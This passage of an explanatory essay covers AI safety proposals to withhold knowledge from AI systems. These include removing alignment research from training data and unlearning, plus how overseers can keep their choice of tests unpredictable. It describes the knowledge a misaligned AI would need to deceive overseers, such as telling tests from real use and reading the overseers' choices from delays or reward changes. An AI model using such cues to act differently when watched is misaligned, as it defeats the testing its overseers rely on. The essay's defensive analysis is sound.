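In a comment on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he thought more urgent problems should come first because the proposal was unlikely to matter. He doubted that developers would give up so much ability for the sake of safety. He also argued that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, it has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in another way. Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim their case is decisive. They recommend that researchers work on AI without human models alongside other approaches, and that developers decide early which approach to take, since half-measures may combine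 the disadvantages of both.

### Would a superintelligence rediscover the rest?

Some people reject all these proposals for very capable systems. In their view, an AI that can reason and keep learning will quickly rediscover any concept its developers left out. Taking away its ability to learn would make it much less useful, so developers are unlikely to do so.

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* takes the opposite view for one kind of knowledge. To deceive its overseers, a misaligned AI would need to know that it was in training, how that training worked, what the overseers were looking for, and how to tell a test from real use. The essay argues that an AI almost certainly could not derive this from scratch, and proposes removing machine learning and AI safety research from the training data. It estimates that excluding just a few websites and categories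 of papers would remove around 80% of the relevant material.

That would also remove knowledge an AI needs to help with safety research. The essay proposes training the AI without the material, checking that it is safe, and only then teaching it the research. Developers would still withhold the details of their tests. Some object that a superintelligence could infer the rest. The essay's reply is that nobody yet knows whether it could, and that little would be lost by trying.

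Fabien Roger takes a position between these two in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). He thinks an AI would find it very hard to rediscover biology, especially virology, or most facts about its own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. With enough time to think, it could probably rediscover ways to gain power, kinds of software vulnerability and methods of persuasion. Removing this second group of knowledge would still help if developers monitored the AI's written reasoning, because the AI would have to rediscover it there.

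Roger expects removal to help during a critical period, when AI systems first become both very useful and very dangerous, but not against a radically superintelligent AI. Removal also has to work, which Roger and Aghyad Deeb tested by retraining models on some of the removed facts and asking about others that could not be inferred from them. On three sets of real-world knowledge, no unlearning method came close to halving the models' accuracy on the other facts, so most of the information was still there. The exception was a set of invented birthdays the researchers had taught the model separately.

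The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of fact. Some facts follow from general laws, so an AI that knows the laws can work them out unless the reasoning is too difficult. Other facts are contingent, meaning they could have been different without breaking any law. For example, an AI can't work out by reasoning how a fair coin landed if nothing it has observed depends on the result.

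A deceptive AI would need to know facts of both kinds. The standard method for training a neural network is a mathematical technique that a capable AI could plausibly reinvent. Whether its overseers will inspect it on a given day is contingent, so the AI can find out only by observing something that depends on their choice.

Biology mixes both. Evolutionary history determined which viruses exist. Physics and chemistry determine how a virus with a known genome behaves, but the calculation may be so hard that an experiment is the only practical way to find out. A more capable AI might need fewer experiments, so Roger's judgment that virology is very hard to rediscover depends on how well an AI can replace experiments with calculation.

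Contingent facts can still be predictable. Suppose overseers choose one of 20 tests. If the AI considers all 20 equally likely, its uncertainty is about 4.3 bits. But if it has read a lot about how people test AI systems, it may expect one particular test with 80% probability and divide the rest equally among the others. Its uncertainty is then only about 1.6 bits, although nobody has told it anything about this choice.

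The overseers can restore the full 4.3 bits by choosing at random after training ends. Greater intelligence would not help the AI predict the choice, since no general knowledge bears on it. The AI could still learn about the choice from later observations, such as a delay before each test or a change in its reward. A more intelligent AI can extract more of the information in those observations, but no more than they contain. To keep the choice secret, the overseers therefore have to control what the AI observes. For facts that follow from general laws, however, they can only hope that the reasoning takes too long or watch for signs that the AI is attempting it.
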